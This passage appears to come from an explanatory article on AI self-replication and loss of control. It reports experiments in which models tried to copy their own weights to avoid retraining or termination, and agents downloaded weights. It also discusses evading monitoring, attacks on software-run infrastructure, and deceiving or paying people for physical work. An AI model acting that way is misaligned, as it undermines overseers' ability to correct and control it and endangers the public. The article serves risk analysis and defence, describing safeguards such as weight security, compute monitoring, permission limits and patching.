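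The physical world is a bigger obstacle. Factories take years to build, and the novices in Hong's trial gained little from expert answers because they still had to do the laboratory work by hand. These limits make it hard for an AI system to build an army or a weapon, but they offer less protection against attacks on existing infrastructure, such as a power grid that runs on software. An AI system could also pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it, though any of them might report it.

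### Do the defenders' tools cancel the attackers'?

People will have AI systems too, and they will start with far more computers, money and legal authority than any rogue system. They can find and fix security flaws, which is hardest with old equipment, and use agents to search networks for unwanted copies of a rogue system.

Self-replication also makes slow detection more dangerous. If an intruder copies itself every hour and defenders take ten days to notice, the defenders would be at a disadvantage even with equally good models. To respond in time, they would have to let their own agents disconnect machines without waiting for a person, which creates new opportunities for accidents and abuse.

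In automated research, a model checking a copy of itself can miss flaws they share. A separately trained model would be a better check, although it might have some of the same flaws.

### Ability without a motive

A catastrophe also needs someone or something that tends towards harm. In a directed attack, people intend the harm. For the other routes, critics can point out that by the end of 2025 AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself, even though models' ability to do so had risen sharply.

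Other experiments show that whether a model tries to replicate depends strongly on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite one by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. In another, by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. Liu and colleagues now test replication while the model faces a persistent threat of termination.

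These results are compatible with AISI's because the experimenters created the pressure. They show that the tendency can appear, but they don't measure how often it would appear in ordinary use. Air and colleagues argue that training agents for long tasks could make it more common, since an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish its task.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats motive, harmful ability and evasion of monitoring as joint requirements, and multiplies their scores. A very capable model can therefore be rated less risky than a mediocre one if it is poor at evading monitoring. For example, a model with 0.8 for motive and ability but 0.1 for evasion gets 0.064, about half the score of a model with 0.5 on all three.

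Across 13 models, the combined scores correlated at 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful objective unnoticed in simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but GPT-5.2 did so much less often. This supports the critics' claim that ability alone does not determine the risk. The evidence is modest because the researchers tested only 13 models and built the simulations from the same traits that the scores measure. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios.

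A harmful motive can also be ordinary, like the wish for a better test score behind the Hugging Face attack. And it doesn't have to be common, because a single successful escape could start a chain of copies.

### Breaking the chains

Securing the weights is the best protection against a frontier model that copies itself. A developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, require several people to approve a transfer, and keep agents away from the systems that enforce these rules. These measures also stop thieves, but they don't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In Palisade's tests, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the original machine.

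Monitoring computer use can catch copies of a model, wherever its weights came from. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and look into unexplained heavy use of AI chips. AI developers can do the same internally by keeping a complete record of which agents are running, for whom and on what. Monitoring works best for models that need large, expensive machines, and would miss a model running on television boxes.

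Limiting an agent's permissions helps against all three chains. An agent that can read code but not change it cannot plant a flaw in its successor, and one without payment details or network access has to get past those limits before it can obtain other computers. Strict limits are expensive and inconvenient because an agent that has to ask for access works more slowly, so developers will be tempted to loosen them as agents improve.

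Fast patching closes the flaws that attackers and self-copying systems need, leaving them fewer targets. A population of copies shrinks once each copy produces fewer than one successor on average. If each copy would otherwise find three usable machines in its lifetime, patching a little over two-thirds of such machines would be enough to shrink the population. Household devices are the hardest to secure because many no longer receive updates, so their owners would have to replace them.

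Safeguards on the strongest commercial models can allow more time for all of this. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it. It recommends using that time to strengthen institutions and deploy beneficial uses of AI. If AI research doubles the speed of progress and open-weight developers keep pace, a six-month buffer shrinks to three.
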